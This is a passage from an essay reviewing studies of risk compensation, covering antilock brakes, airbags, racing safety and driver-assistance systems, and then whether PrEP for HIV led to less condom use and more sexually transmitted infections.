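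Antilock brakes worked well on test tracks. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) describes 494 straight-line emergency stops that the US road safety agency, NHTSA, ran with the system on. The car did not swing sideways in any of them. With the system off, cars swung sideways in 72 of 88 stops on one very slippery surface. Antilock brakes shortened stops by 14% on wet asphalt or concrete and by 5% on dry concrete, but lengthened them by 28% on gravel.

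An analysis of German crash records predicted that fitting every car with the brakes would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%. By the break-even formula, an 11 to 18% rise in risky driving would cancel a direct effect of that size.

### Munich's taxi drivers

Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, looked for such a rise among taxi drivers in Munich. They randomly assigned drivers to cabs that were identical except that some had antilock brakes. They wanted to test Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, which predicts that better brakes will not reduce accidents in the long run.

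They collected accident records from 1981 to 1983. Wilde gives a total of 747 accidents in his book *Target Risk* (1994). The cabs with antilock brakes had a slightly higher accident rate than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to Vrolix's review for the Flemish road safety centre Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006).

In 1985 and 1986 the researchers used instruments to record how the two groups accelerated and braked, and observers rode in the cabs posing as ordinary passengers. Drivers with antilock brakes went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and braked very hard more often. They also got into more situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. In a further year of accident records the two groups had similar accident rates overall, but the cabs with antilock brakes had more accidents on slippery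 roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

The accident counts can hardly distinguish complete compensation from none. Even if the two groups had driven equally far and shared the 747 accidents equally, chance alone could have moved the ratio of their accident rates by about 14% in either direction, which is roughly the whole benefit that engineers expected. The observations of driving are much stronger evidence, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups differed so consistently to begin with.

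Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways in which drivers compensated, and not all of them were sensible trades of safety for speed. For example, drivers paid less attention and overestimated what the brakes could do in some conditions. A driver who overestimates the brakes can give up more safety than they provide.

Sagberg and colleagues (1997), in *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*, found something similar when they filmed taxis on the road to Oslo's airport. Cabs with antilock brakes followed the vehicle in front by 2.2 seconds on average, and cabs without them by 2.8. At 80 km/h the difference is 13 metres. Going by the American track tests, antilock brakes would shorten a 40-metre stop on a wet road by less than 6 metres. But the drivers were not randomly assigned to their cabs, and drivers who like to follow closely may also prefer cabs with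 better brakes.

Taxi drivers are also unusual in that a faster trip lets them pick up the next fare sooner. Ordinary motorists have less to gain.

### Antilock brakes across a whole country

In American crash records from the early 1990s, fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road were 28% more common, relative to other crashes, in cars with antilock brakes than in slightly older cars of the same models without them. One suspected cause was that drivers did not know how to use the new brakes. They had learned to pump the pedal on slippery roads, which defeats an antilock system, and some may have lifted their foot when the pedal began to vibrate. From 1995, safety organisations ran campaigns telling people to keep pressing the pedal.

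Kahane and Dang then analysed crashes from 1995 to 2007. For cars with and without antilock brakes, they compared the number of crashes that brakes might affect with the number that brakes could not affect, such as being hit while standing still. This comparison controls for how much people drive, but it could miss changes in driving that also alter a car's chance of being hit.

| Type of crash, passenger cars | Fatal crashes | All crashes |
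| --- | --- | --- |
| Running off the road | +9% | +1% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −13% | +8% |
| Culpable collision with another vehicle | −4% | −17% |
| All types | −1% | −6% |

So the brakes had almost no net effect on fatal crashes, but they prevented some less serious ones. The 6% fall in all crashes contradicts the strong claim that drivers always use up the whole benefit. It is consistent with the Munich accident counts, which were too few to show a fall that small.

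The rise in fatal run-off-road crashes could be due to risk compensation. The increase was 34% on wet, snowy or icy roads and a statistically insignificant 4% on dry ones, as we would expect if drivers trusted the brakes too much in bad weather. But the cause could also be mechanical. If a panicking driver wrenches the steering wheel, a car with locked wheels does not turn, while a car with antilock brakes does and may leave the road. Kahane and Dang note that average drivers might steer too boldly in an emergency, but they found no convincing explanation for the increase. The fall in pedestrian deaths is evidence against a general increase in reckless driving.

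An earlier study of two-car crashes in five states provides better evidence of compensation. Leonard Evans and Gerrish found that cars with antilock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the car ahead on wet roads but 23% more likely to do so on dry ones, with a margin of error of 15 percentage points either way for the dry-road figure. Antilock brakes make little difference to stopping on dry roads, so that increase is hard to explain without some change in driving. Cars with antilock brakes were also about 30% more likely to be hit from behind on wet roads. This harms other people even if nobody takes more risk, because a car that stops sooner leaves less room for a following car with ordinary brakes.

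### Airbags and antilock brakes in Washington State

Drivers notice airbags less than brakes, so airbags are less likely to cause compensation. But in the early 1990s, Peterson, Hoffer and Millner found that injury insurance claims rose for car models that had just acquired airbags, relative to other models. They found this in two of the four pairs of years they compared. Harless and Hoffer later questioned whether rental cars had caused the increase.

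Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, surveyed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and matched them to the state's accident records for 1992 to 1996. In those years, 271 of the drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to a car with antilock brakes.

It is hard to separate the effects of these devices from the characteristics of the people who buy them. Some drivers may be more cautious than their age, education and mileage would suggest, making them both more likely to buy an airbag and less likely to crash. Winston and colleagues therefore estimated four equations together, for having an airbag, having antilock brakes, having a collision, and having an accident with a visible injury. If drivers do differ in this way, the unexplained parts of the equations will be correlated, and joint estimation can use that correlation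 to separate the effect of the driver's caution from that of the airbag.

Adjusting for selection works best with instruments, like the belt laws that Cohen and Einav used. Winston and colleagues studied airbags and antilock brakes, and used insurance discounts for the devices and previous ownership of a car that had them as instruments. They found that married and college-educated drivers were more likely to have airbags, and they took this and similar patterns as a sign that safety-conscious people buy safety devices. After adjusting for selection, they found no statistically significant effect of either device on collisions or injuries. They concluded that drivers had traded the added safety for quicker trips.

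That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. They had no data on anyone's speed, so they inferred a change in driving from the lack of a detectable change in accidents. Only 16 of the 646 accidents in the original sample involved a visible injury or worse. In a footnote, they estimate that airbags reduced such accidents by about 20%, with a standard error of 25%, so the plausible range runs from roughly 70% fewer to 30% more. They acknowledge that they cannot reject partial or complete offset, but they cannot reject zero offset either.

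They also use two different engineering predictions for injuries. In the main text, NHTSA's engineers expect airbags to reduce injuries by 20% and deaths by up to 40%. In the footnote, the predicted reduction in visible injuries or worse is "as much as 40 percent", from which they infer that "considerable offsetting behavior is clearly occurring". The estimated offset share is about half if 40% is the right comparison, but zero if 20% is, because airbags then performed just as the engineers expected.

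The result for collisions fits risk compensation even less well. An airbag cannot prevent a collision, so any effect it has on collisions should come from changes in driving. If drivers with airbags became more aggressive, they should have had more collisions. The estimate suggests they had fewer, although it is also statistically insignificant.

The method used to separate the effect of airbags from differences among the people who buy them has its own weakness. Drivers who have already owned a car with an airbag may be more careful in ways the survey did not measure. The discount variable records whether a driver received a discount for an airbag, which people without one generally could not, so it is partly a result of the purchase rather than an independent cause of it.

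### Racing drivers

Racing avoids many of these problems. NASCAR, the main American stock-car racing organisation, has similar cars, compulsory harnesses and highly skilled drivers, and it mostly avoids racing in the wet. The same people race repeatedly on the same tracks while the cars become safer. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) used these conditions to test for compensation. Its data ran from 1972 to 1993, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015).

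Sobel and Nesbit found strong evidence that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. According to the summary of their results in The New Zealand Initiative's *Does society's suppression of risk actually increase risk-taking behaviour?*, accidents rose but drivers became less likely to be injured. The recklessness therefore offset only part of the safety gain.

Andrew Maness later studied 662 races between 1994 and 2013 and estimated that a 10% improvement in driver safety raised recklessness by as much as 3.8%, according to the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014). If the improvement means 10% less harm for a given amount of reckless driving, a 3.8% rise in recklessness would leave 0.90 × 1.038 = 0.934 of the original harm. Harm would then fall by 6.6% instead of 10%, so the added recklessness would offset at most about a third of the safety gain.

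The period Maness studied includes three major changes: a device that restrains the driver's head and neck, walls that absorb some of the impact, and a safer car design called the Car of Tomorrow. Jayski's *Study* (2007) reported Nesbit's prediction that drivers would take more risks in the new car and that crashes would settle at a higher rate once everyone had learned to drive it. Maness estimated that the three changes together increased the number of wrecked vehicles by 3.6%. This increase matters little if the changes also made crashes far less deadly, as they may well have. ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* reported a five-year period with 3,000 crashes and no deaths in competition.

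In *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, Pope and Tollison (2010) compared NASCAR races before and after a major safety rule requiring drivers to use head restraints. They found more accidents on the track after the rule, and more danger to spectators and pit crews, whom the restraints do not protect.

Early Formula One drivers may have fully offset the benefits of safety changes. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, because drivers became more reckless.

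These studies have confounders too. A new car can handle differently as well as protect its driver better, and tougher competition can cause more crashes whether or not the cars are safer. Some of the evidence on recklessness comes from cautions, the periods when officials slow the race after an incident, and if officials become stricter they will call more cautions even if nobody drives differently. Still, several studies of different periods and rules found an effect in the same direction, and racing is where we should most expect to find it.

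A little extra speed is worth much more to a racing driver than to a commuter. A commuter who drives 1% faster on a 15-minute trip arrives nine seconds earlier. A racing driver who averages 1% more speed than a rival over 500 miles finishes almost five miles ahead, which is about two laps of a large oval track. Prize money and careers depend on much smaller gaps. So when a safer car makes aggressive passes less dangerous, a racing driver has a strong motive to attempt more of them, while a commuter stuck behind a lorry has little to gain.

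Pfafferott, in *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design*, reports that an OECD expert group listed conditions much like Hedlund's, plus immediate feedback. Racing meets all of them. Racing drivers also gain by beating each other, so if they all respond to safer cars by taking more risk, the risk rises for everyone but there is still only one winner. This makes racing a tempting analogy for competition between AI companies.

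### Driver assistance in Texas

In 2006 Winston and two colleagues, including Maheshri, warned that drivers might respond to new collision-avoidance systems by following more closely at higher speeds or paying less attention. In *AI at the Wheel* (2026), Maheshri, Winston and Wu tested the effects of these systems by studying driver-assistance packages that include automatic emergency braking, warnings when a car drifts out of its lane, blind-spot protection and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front.

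The researchers combined the records of every vehicle registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018 with police accident reports. The data include cars that never crashed, so they can reflect accidents that the systems prevented.

Maheshri and colleagues measured how the gap in accidents between *trims* of the same car model changed when one trim gained driver assistance. Trims are the versions of a model that a carmaker sells, such as a basic edition and a luxury one. Acura put driver assistance in the top trim of its MDX from the 2015 model year and in the middle trim from 2018, but never in the bottom trim during the period. Measuring the change in the gap cancels out lasting differences between the trims' buyers, which would distort a comparison of top-trim and bottom-trim cars. It also cancels out anything else that changed in every MDX that year, which would distort a comparison of 2015 and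 2014 cars.

Driver assistance reduced single-vehicle accidents by 14% and multi-vehicle accidents by 11%. It reduced fatal single-vehicle accidents by about a third, perhaps because a lane warning can wake a drowsy driver before the car leaves the road. The estimated effect on fatal multi-vehicle accidents was close to zero, with a range from a 22% fall to a 28% rise.

The method could still overstate the benefit if careful drivers chose the top trim because it now had driver assistance. Maheshri and colleagues found that people who bought these trims after the systems were added were slightly more likely to be married and educated, much like the airbag buyers in Washington, but nearly all the differences were under 5%. Early and late adopters had also had similar crash rates before they got the systems. Higher trims include many other features, such as leather seats, so driver assistance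 was probably not the main attraction for most buyers. Selection may have contributed a little to the results, but it is unlikely to explain a fall of a third in fatal accidents.

Maheshri and colleagues rightly point out that their estimates already include any change in driving. If drivers with emergency braking text more, the accidents this causes are in the Texas records. The 14% fall in single-vehicle accidents is therefore what remains after compensation, which is the figure a regulator needs. But it does not show that drivers ignored the added safety. Estimating their behavioural response requires knowing the direct effect, meaning the effect if driving had not changed, which the study did not estimate. The table shows what the 14% fall would imply under different assumptions.

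| Assumed direct effect | Implied change in risky driving | Offset share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | −4% | −40% |
| 14% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | +8% | 30% |
| 30% | +23% | 53% |
| 40% | +43% | 65% |

The first row is possible because warnings can make drivers more careful. The last row is also possible, and would mean drivers had offset about two-thirds of a very large benefit. The mileage data are inconclusive. Cars with driver assistance covered an estimated 4% more miles, but the range was from about 4% fewer to 12% more.

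Experiments with early adaptive cruise control suggest that drivers did compensate to some extent. In one driving simulator, people using it drove faster and left smaller minimum gaps. In another, drivers reacted too late to a stationary queue that the system could not detect, even though the researchers had told them about its limits. On a Canadian test track, 18 drivers had to brake when the brake lights of the car ahead came on. They braked within a safe time about a third less often when using the system. These studies were small, and cruise control is only one part of a modern driver-assistance package. Emergency braking may provoke less compensation than cruise control because it rarely intervenes, so drivers have few chances to learn how much they can rely on it.

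The Texas results also leave open whether driver assistance made other road users less safe. Maheshri and colleagues did not estimate the effect on pedestrians and cyclists separately, and the range for the effect on fatal multi-vehicle accidents is wide enough to include substantial harm. They suggest that driver assistance is better at stopping a car from hitting something than at protecting it from being hit, and that multi-vehicle deaths may fall as more cars have these systems.

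## PrEP, condom use and sexually transmitted infections

Studies of cars have trouble separating the effect of a safety device from changes in how people drive once they have it. Separating effect from behaviour should be easier with PrEP, because it prevents HIV but not the other infections that people catch through the same kinds of sex. PrEP is usually a daily pill containing two antiviral drugs, tenofovir and emtricitabine. Gonorrhoea, chlamydia and syphilis are bacterial, so the pill has no effect on them, whereas condoms reduce the risk of all three as well as HIV.

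PrEP has no direct effect on sexually transmitted infections (STIs) other than HIV. If people on PrEP give up condoms or find more partners, they should therefore catch more of these infections, roughly in line with their increased exposure. Pedestrian deaths serve the same purpose in the seat belt studies. Laboratory tests can also detect STIs, so researchers need not rely on what people say about their sex lives.

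Most of the research concerns gay and bisexual men, who were the majority of early users after American regulators approved the pill in 2012.

### iPrEx and PROUD

iPrEx, the placebo-controlled trial discussed earlier, enrolled 2,499 men who have sex with men and transgender women in six countries. PrEP reduced HIV infections by 44% overall and by 92% among participants with detectable levels of the drug. Many of the others were simply not taking their pills.

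*No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial* (Marcus, Glidden and colleagues, 2013) reports syphilis rates as well as participants' own accounts of their behaviour. Between the first and third years, new syphilis cases fell from 6.3 to 3.9 per 100 people per year in the drug arm and from 5.6 to 3.9 in the placebo arm. The decline is weak evidence against risk compensation, because participants did not know whether they were receiving the drug or a placebo, and staff counselled them every month about reducing risk.

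Comparing participants by what they believed they were taking adds only a little evidence. Among those who were avoiding receptive anal sex without a condom when they enrolled, participants who thought they had the drug and thought it worked well were 0.8 times as likely to start having it as those who thought they had the placebo, but this estimate was imprecise, with a range of 0.3 to 2.1. Only about a quarter of participants rated PrEP as highly effective.

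After the results came out, researchers offered the active drug to participants in iPrEx and two other trials. Reported condomless sex fell by similar amounts among those who accepted and those who declined. Writing in 2015, Dunn and Glidden cautioned that participants had chosen whether to take the drug, and they considered PROUD the most robust evidence then available.

The open PROUD trial compared immediate with deferred PrEP in 544 men at 13 English clinics. McCormack, Dunn and colleagues (2016), in *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)*, reported 3 new HIV infections in the immediate group and 20 in the deferred group. The rates were 1.2 and 9.0 per 100 person-years, a reduction of 86% (90% confidence interval 64 to 96%). The gap was so large that the trial's steering committee ended the deferral early. The three men infected in the immediate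 group seem not to have been taking PrEP when they caught HIV.

The 86% reduction already includes the effect of any compensation. It is also much larger than the 44% in iPrEx, whereas critics of PrEP had feared it would be smaller. The difference is probably because men who knew they had a real drug took it more reliably, so the two trials can't be combined to work out how much behaviour changed.

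The evidence on behaviour in PROUD is mixed. After a year the two groups reported similar numbers of anal sex partners, but 21% of the immediate group and 12% of the deferred group reported receptive anal sex without a condom with ten or more partners. This difference was statistically significant, though only 406 men returned the one-year questionnaire.

During follow-up, 57% of tested men in the immediate group and 50% in the deferred group had at least one bacterial STI. Men in the immediate group were also screened more often, 4.2 times each compared with 3.6, because they came to the clinic to collect their pills. After adjusting for the number of screens, McCormack and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.07 for any STI, with a 90% interval of 0.78 to 1.46. For rectal gonorrhoea or chlamydia, which usually results from receptive sex without a condom, the odds ratio was 1.00.

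An odds ratio of 1.46 would raise the share of men with an STI from 50% to about 59%. If infections occur at random among men, that corresponds to roughly 30% more infections per man. PROUD is therefore consistent with either no compensation or a moderate amount. It also counted each man with an STI only once, so it would have missed an increase from one infection a year to three. Adjusting for testing could have hidden some compensation too. If riskier sex caused symptoms that led men to get extra tests, the adjustment would remove part of the effect of riskier sex.

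### Before and after starting PrEP

Traeger, Schroeder and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Pre-exposure Prophylaxis for the Prevention of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infection*, reviewed 17 studies in which men knew they were taking PrEP. PROUD was the only randomised trial, and most of the others followed men from before they started PrEP until some months after. Eight of the 17, with 4,388 participants, had STI data that could be pooled.

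| Outcome | Studies | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any STI | 8 | 1.24 | 0.99–1.54 |
| Any rectal STI | 6 | 1.39 | 1.03–1.87 |
| Rectal chlamydia | 4 | 1.59 | 1.19–2.13 |
| Gonorrhoea, any site | 5 | 1.13 | 0.78–1.64 |
| Syphilis | 6 | 1.12 | 0.86–1.47 |
| Any STI, studies ending before 2016 | 4 | 1.05 | 0.86–1.27 |
| Any STI, studies ending in 2016 or later | 4 | 1.47 | 1.05–2.05 |

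If 20% of men test positive before starting PrEP, an odds ratio of 1.24 means that about 24% do after starting it. The increase was clearest for rectal infections, as we would expect if men were using condoms less often.

Traeger and colleagues suggest that the later studies found more STIs because men had come to trust PrEP. This is plausible and, if true, means that the early studies understate risk compensation. But a gap this large between the earlier and later studies would arise by chance about one time in eleven, so the evidence is only suggestive.

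The studies measured condom use in too many ways for Traeger and colleagues to pool the results. None found a significant increase in the share of men having any condomless sex, but several found that men who already had condomless sex were having more of it. In Seattle, the share who never used condoms rose from 10% to 24% within nine months. In Rhode Island, the average number of condomless sex partners per three-month period rose from 2.0 to 3.3, while the total number of partners did not change significantly.

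Kumar, Haderxhanaj and Spicknall (2021), in *Reviewing PrEP's Effect on STI Incidence*, later reviewed 16 papers, 14 of them on men's behaviour before and after starting PrEP. They called the changes in condom use inconsistent, but much of the inconsistency comes from differences in how researchers measured condom use. All four papers that measured how often men had condomless sex found an increase. Three of these increases were significant, and the largest more than doubled the rate. Of the seven papers that measured only whether men had any condomless sex, three found a significant increase and four found no significant change.

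Whether a man has any condomless sex is a poor measure of risk compensation in these studies, because most participants were already having some. PROUD enrolled only men who had had condomless sex in the previous 90 days. A man who went from skipping condoms once a month to never using them would be recorded as having condomless sex both before and after the change.

Men on PrEP did not generally have more partners than before. Three of seven papers in Kumar and colleagues' review found a significant fall in the number of partners, and none found a significant rise, although counselling or embarrassment may have lowered the number men reported. The total amount of anal sex did not change significantly. In one study with a comparison group, men on PrEP had more HIV-positive partners than before, while men not on PrEP had fewer. So men who compensated mostly relaxed the precautions that PrEP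 replaced, which were using condoms and avoiding partners with HIV, and that seems sensible.

### Why STI diagnoses can rise without riskier sex

Men on PrEP usually visit a clinic every three months, and many STIs in the throat and rectum cause no symptoms. In a 2017 survey in Portland, Oregon, described by Kumar and colleagues, 92% of men on PrEP had been screened for an STI in the past year, compared with 60% of other men. Over the same period, 69% of men on PrEP had been screened for rectal gonorrhoea and chlamydia, compared with 26% of other men.

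More frequent testing can greatly increase diagnoses. Suppose that 100 men catch 20 symptomless infections a year, and that each infection would clear up without treatment after six months. Testing once a year finds only the infections present that day, which is about 10. Testing every three months finds all 20, so diagnoses double even though nobody has changed his behaviour.

More testing can also hide compensation when researchers measure the share of tests that are positive. In the same example, 10% of annual tests are positive but only 5% of quarterly ones are, because infections have less time to accumulate between tests. Traeger and colleagues compared the share of men testing positive, so if men began testing more often when they started PrEP, some of their odds ratios could be too low.

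*Sexually transmitted infections among pre-exposure prophylaxis users in a Swedish multi-centre cohort* (2025) draws on the records of 199 men. Their rate of gonorrhoea and chlamydia diagnoses rose by 56% after they started PrEP, but they were also tested about 70% more often. It is impossible to tell how much of the rise came from changes in behaviour without knowing how many infections went undetected when the men were tested less often.

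Testing also prevents infections, because a man who gets treatment sooner has less time to infect others. *A Prospective Incidence Study on Sexually Transmitted Infections and HIV* (2026) followed 1,017 men at increased risk of STIs, most of them on PrEP, and screened them every three months for up to a year. Chlamydia infections fell by 24% and gonorrhoea by 26% over that time, while syphilis stayed about the same. Some of the fall may have happened without the screening, if men joined the study during an unusually risky period.

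A PrEP programme therefore has a small direct effect on STIs, even though the pill itself has none. A flat STI rate could reflect unchanged behaviour, or riskier behaviour offset by faster treatment.

Some of the increase in STIs began before PrEP. A simple before-and-after comparison attributes any existing upward trend to the drug.

Men who start PrEP also tend to have an unusually high risk of STIs already. In PROUD, 64% had been diagnosed with an STI in the year before they joined. An earlier meta-analysis, discussed by Traeger and colleagues, found that men in PrEP studies were 11 to 45 times as likely to be diagnosed with an STI as men in other studies. Risk compensation could hardly produce a gap that large, and differences between the groups and in how often they tested explain it better.

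Comparing men's STI rates before and after they start PrEP avoids this problem but introduces another. American guidelines recommend PrEP to men who have recently had an STI, so many start when their infection rate is unusually high. Their rate would then tend to fall even without PrEP, which could hide a moderate rise caused by risk compensation.

*HIV Pre-exposure Prophylaxis Does Not Increase Gonorrhea and Chlamydia Incidence* (2025) handles testing better than most of this research because it tested its participants, young Black and Hispanic men in Los Angeles, every six months whether or not they were on PrEP. While on PrEP, the men had an average of 2.5 more condomless partners per six months, but gonorrhoea and chlamydia did not increase. They also had more tests outside the study while on PrEP, so quicker treatment may have prevented infections that the extra partners would otherwise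 have caused.

### Condom use among men not on PrEP

Men who never take PrEP may also use condoms less, especially if they think their partners are taking it. Holt, Lea and colleagues (2018), in *Community-level changes in condom use and uptake of HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis*, looked for this effect in annual surveys of gay and bisexual men in Sydney and Melbourne. They analysed 16,827 responses from men who had recently had sex with casual partners.

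PrEP use grew rapidly after the two states began large projects in 2016. The share of these men who were on PrEP and having condomless casual sex rose from 1% in 2013 to 16% in 2017. The share who always used condoms with casual partners fell from 46% to 31%. Among men without an HIV diagnosis who were not on PrEP, consistent condom use fell from 49% to 40%, and condomless sex rose from 30% to 39%.

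Holt and colleagues think the introduction of PrEP most likely caused the recent fall in condom use. Condom use had been declining slowly for more than 15 years, but most of the overall fall since 2013 happened between 2016 and 2017. However, one of the researchers told Christina Vogt of Consultant360 (2018) that the data "suggest but don't prove" an effect on men not on PrEP.

The caution is justified, because the men not on PrEP in 2017 were a different group from those in 2013. The 2017 survey included 2,986 men with casual partners who were not on PrEP and had no HIV diagnosis, and 652 men on PrEP who were having condomless casual sex. If all 3,638 had behaved like the men not on PrEP in 2013, about 1,780 of them would always have used condoms. Suppose 652 of those 1,780 had then switched to PrEP and nobody else had changed. Men who always used condoms would make up 38% of those still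 not on PrEP, close to the 40% in the survey. So condom use among men not on PrEP could have fallen only because condom users left the group.

If the men who took PrEP had instead already been having condomless sex, their move to PrEP would have *raised* condom use among the remaining men to about 60%. The truth is probably in between. The state projects aimed to enrol men at high risk, many of whom must already have been having condomless sex, so at least some of the remaining men probably did give up condoms. Surveys that draw a new sample each year cannot show how many.

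San Francisco provides somewhat better evidence of this wider effect. Holt and colleagues report that from 2011 to 2014, PrEP use among HIV-negative men in the city rose from 0% to 9.6%, while consistent condom use fell from 30.5% to 17.5%. Even if every PrEP user had previously used condoms consistently and then stopped, that would explain only 9.6 points of the 13-point fall. Condom use may also have been falling for other reasons.

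HIV still fell sharply. Keen, Nigro and colleagues (2025), in *Progress towards the UNAIDS 2030 HIV prevention target in New South Wales*, counted diagnoses in gay and bisexual men who showed evidence of having caught HIV within the past year. In the state, which includes Sydney, these diagnoses fell from 141 in 2015 to 93 in 2017, 83 in 2019 and 43 in 2022. The COVID-19 pandemic may have contributed to the fall after 2019, but not to the earlier ones.

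The fall was also largest where PrEP was most common. In the inner Sydney postcodes with the most gay residents, all new HIV diagnoses among gay and bisexual men were 88% lower in 2022 than in 2008–2012, compared with 32% lower in the areas with the fewest gay residents. Among surveyed men having condomless casual sex, 82% were on PrEP in the areas with the most gay residents and 61% in those with the fewest. The larger fall in inner Sydney was not all due to PrEP, because testing was also more common there and more men with HIV were getting treatment that stops them from passing on the virus. But if risk compensation had cancelled the benefit of PrEP, the effect should have been most visible in inner Sydney.

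Scotland also expanded PrEP rapidly. Coverage among gay and bisexual men attending sexual health services reached 45%, more than double its level in the programme's early years. In *Sustained effect of Scotland's HIV pre‐exposure prophylaxis programme on transmission*, Yeung, Estcourt and colleagues (2026) reported a lasting reduction in HIV transmission.

A man who stops using condoms without taking PrEP depends on other people's protection. In Australia, enough men took PrEP to outweigh the decline in condom use, at least at first. HIV i-Base, a British organisation that publishes information on HIV treatment, noted that the decline would matter more if PrEP use later dropped, because communities might then need to rebuild the habit of using condoms.

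### HIV infections prevented and STIs added

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 men with the same HIV risk as PROUD's deferred group, 90 would catch HIV in a year without PrEP. They would also catch 700 other STIs, roughly the number implied by PROUD's figures if infections occur at random. On PrEP, the men in this example increase their sexual exposure by 30%, which is about the largest increase consistent with PROUD's STI data. The table compares the 44% effectiveness in iPrEx, where many people skipped their pills, with the 92% among participants with detectable drug levels.

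| | No PrEP | PrEP at 44% | PrEP at 92% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HIV infections, unchanged behaviour | 90 | 50 | 7 |
| HIV infections, 30% more exposure | – | 66 | 9 |
| Offset share for HIV | – | 38% | 3% |
| Other STIs, 30% more exposure | 700 | 910 | 910 |

With good adherence, PrEP prevents 81 HIV infections and risk compensation adds 210 other STIs, or about 2.6 for each HIV infection prevented. Most people would accept those added STIs to prevent the HIV infections, since bacterial STIs are usually curable and HIV requires treatment for life. More frequent testing would reduce the added STIs, although it would also detect more of those that occur.

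The ratio is less favourable for men at lower risk of HIV. McCormack and colleagues cite a national estimate of 1.34 HIV infections per 100 person-years for men attending English sexual health clinics. In 1,000 such men, PrEP that cut infections by 92% would prevent about 12 a year. If these men caught 300 other STIs a year without PrEP, a 30% rise would add 90, or 7 to 8 for each HIV infection prevented.

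The worst case is a man who always used condoms, gives them up and then often misses his pills. Suppose condoms had cut his HIV risk by 80%, so that giving them up multiplies his risk by five. PrEP that is 92% effective would still reduce his risk to 40% of its original level, but PrEP that is 44% effective would leave it at 2.8 times that level. PROUD did not enrol men who always used condoms.

### Recent evidence and injectable PrEP

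Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover more women and more countries outside the rich world. *Oral preexposure prophylaxis use and the risk of bacterial sexually transmitted infections* (Mukasa, Kinuthia and colleagues, 2026) reports on 650 women at elevated risk of HIV who were offered PrEP in Kenyan family planning clinics. Over the next year, 19.2% of those who started PrEP at enrolment and 18.9% of those who declined had gonorrhoea or chlamydia. The researchers tested stored urine from both groups after the study ended, so differences in testing cannot explain the result.

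However, the women chose whether to take PrEP, and after adjustment the plausible range ran from 24% fewer infections to 61% more. Women who took their pills consistently had the lowest STI rate, at 6.0%, compared with 12.7% for women not on PrEP and 16.5% for inconsistent users. The pills cannot prevent these infections, so the women who took them consistently were probably more careful in other ways too.

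Sex workers have also shown little sign of compensating. In the Dakar trial described earlier, *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers*, neither a referral for PrEP nor its use significantly changed whether women used a condom with their last client. Senegal gives registered sex workers free condoms and advises those on PrEP to keep using them.

*PrEP Use Among Female Sex Workers* (2019) used biological markers of semen exposure rather than women's own accounts and found no rise in unprotected sex. It explains the result using Hedlund's four conditions. The women knew about PrEP and probably had enough control to give up condoms, but many took their pills irregularly and may not have felt protected, and they may not have wanted to take more risk.

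Results for men in developing countries point more towards compensation. *Tenofovir to Prevent HIV Infection in Western China* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which the group receiving the drug had slightly riskier sexual behaviour. *HIV Preventive Measures' Adoption Among Men Who Have Sex With Men* (2026), a review covering West and Central Africa, found few data. One study in four countries linked greater PrEP use to more condomless anal sex and more sex with long-term partners, but this could be because men having more condomless sex had more reason to take PrEP.

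Lenacapavir, a form of PrEP that clinicians inject every six months, removes the need to remember a daily pill. Collins (2026) reported in *CROI 2026* that women receiving it in a large trial in Africa had two HIV infections by week 52, compared with 52 infections in a group assigned to a daily pill. If an injection is 98% effective, exposure would have to rise fifty-fold to cancel its benefit against HIV. A man who gives up condoms and forgets his pills would also be much safer with the injections, as long as he keeps returning for them.

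Like iPrEx, the blinded phase of this trial cannot show whether people compensate. Open-label extensions could provide better evidence. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Scientifically, lenacapavir PrEP takes a victory lap. But now worries about access* (2026) reported only one infection on open-label lenacapavir across the extensions of two trials. But this result concerns HIV infections, and good evidence on condom use under injectable PrEP is still lacking.

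People who have two appointments a year instead of four could also get fewer STI tests. Diagnoses might then fall even as infections rose, which is the opposite of the bias in many studies of pills.

Kenya introduced lenacapavir in February 2026. *Anti-HIV drug does not fuel risky sex or STIs, study finds* (Muchangi, 2026) reported that this had increased fears of riskier sex, but the study it covered, by Mukasa and colleagues, was of women taking pills. Their findings are mildly reassuring about lenacapavir, but people may respond differently to a drug that protects them better and that they cannot forget to take.

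### Is giving up condoms a harm?

Many people find that condoms reduce pleasure and intimacy. If PrEP lets a man have the sex he prefers with less fear of HIV, he benefits from using fewer condoms, much as a driver in Peltzman's model benefits from arriving earlier. A count of infections leaves out this benefit. On this view, it is a mistake to treat condom use as a goal in itself, because its main purpose was to prevent a disease that PrEP now prevents at least as well.

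UNSW, where Holt and several of his colleagues work, objected in *Lancet HIV paper garners international attention* (2018) that some news coverage of their findings was stigmatising because it suggested that PrEP had made men complacent, a word few people would use for a driver who goes a little faster in a safer car.

Condoms still prevent other STIs, and in HCPLive's *Introduction of PrEP coincides with drop in condom use* (2018), the commentator Phanuphak suggested that health services could promote them mainly for this purpose where HIV risk has become truly low. She doubted that gonorrhoea and chlamydia would decline soon, even with testing every three months. She also thought gay and bisexual men might worry less about these infections because they usually cause no symptoms and do not lead to complications such as pelvic inflammatory disease in men.

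When a person gives up condoms, others bear some of this harm. He can pass an infection to a partner, who may pass it to others, including women for whom the consequences are worse. Partners may agree to sex without a condom, but the people they later infect have no say in that decision.

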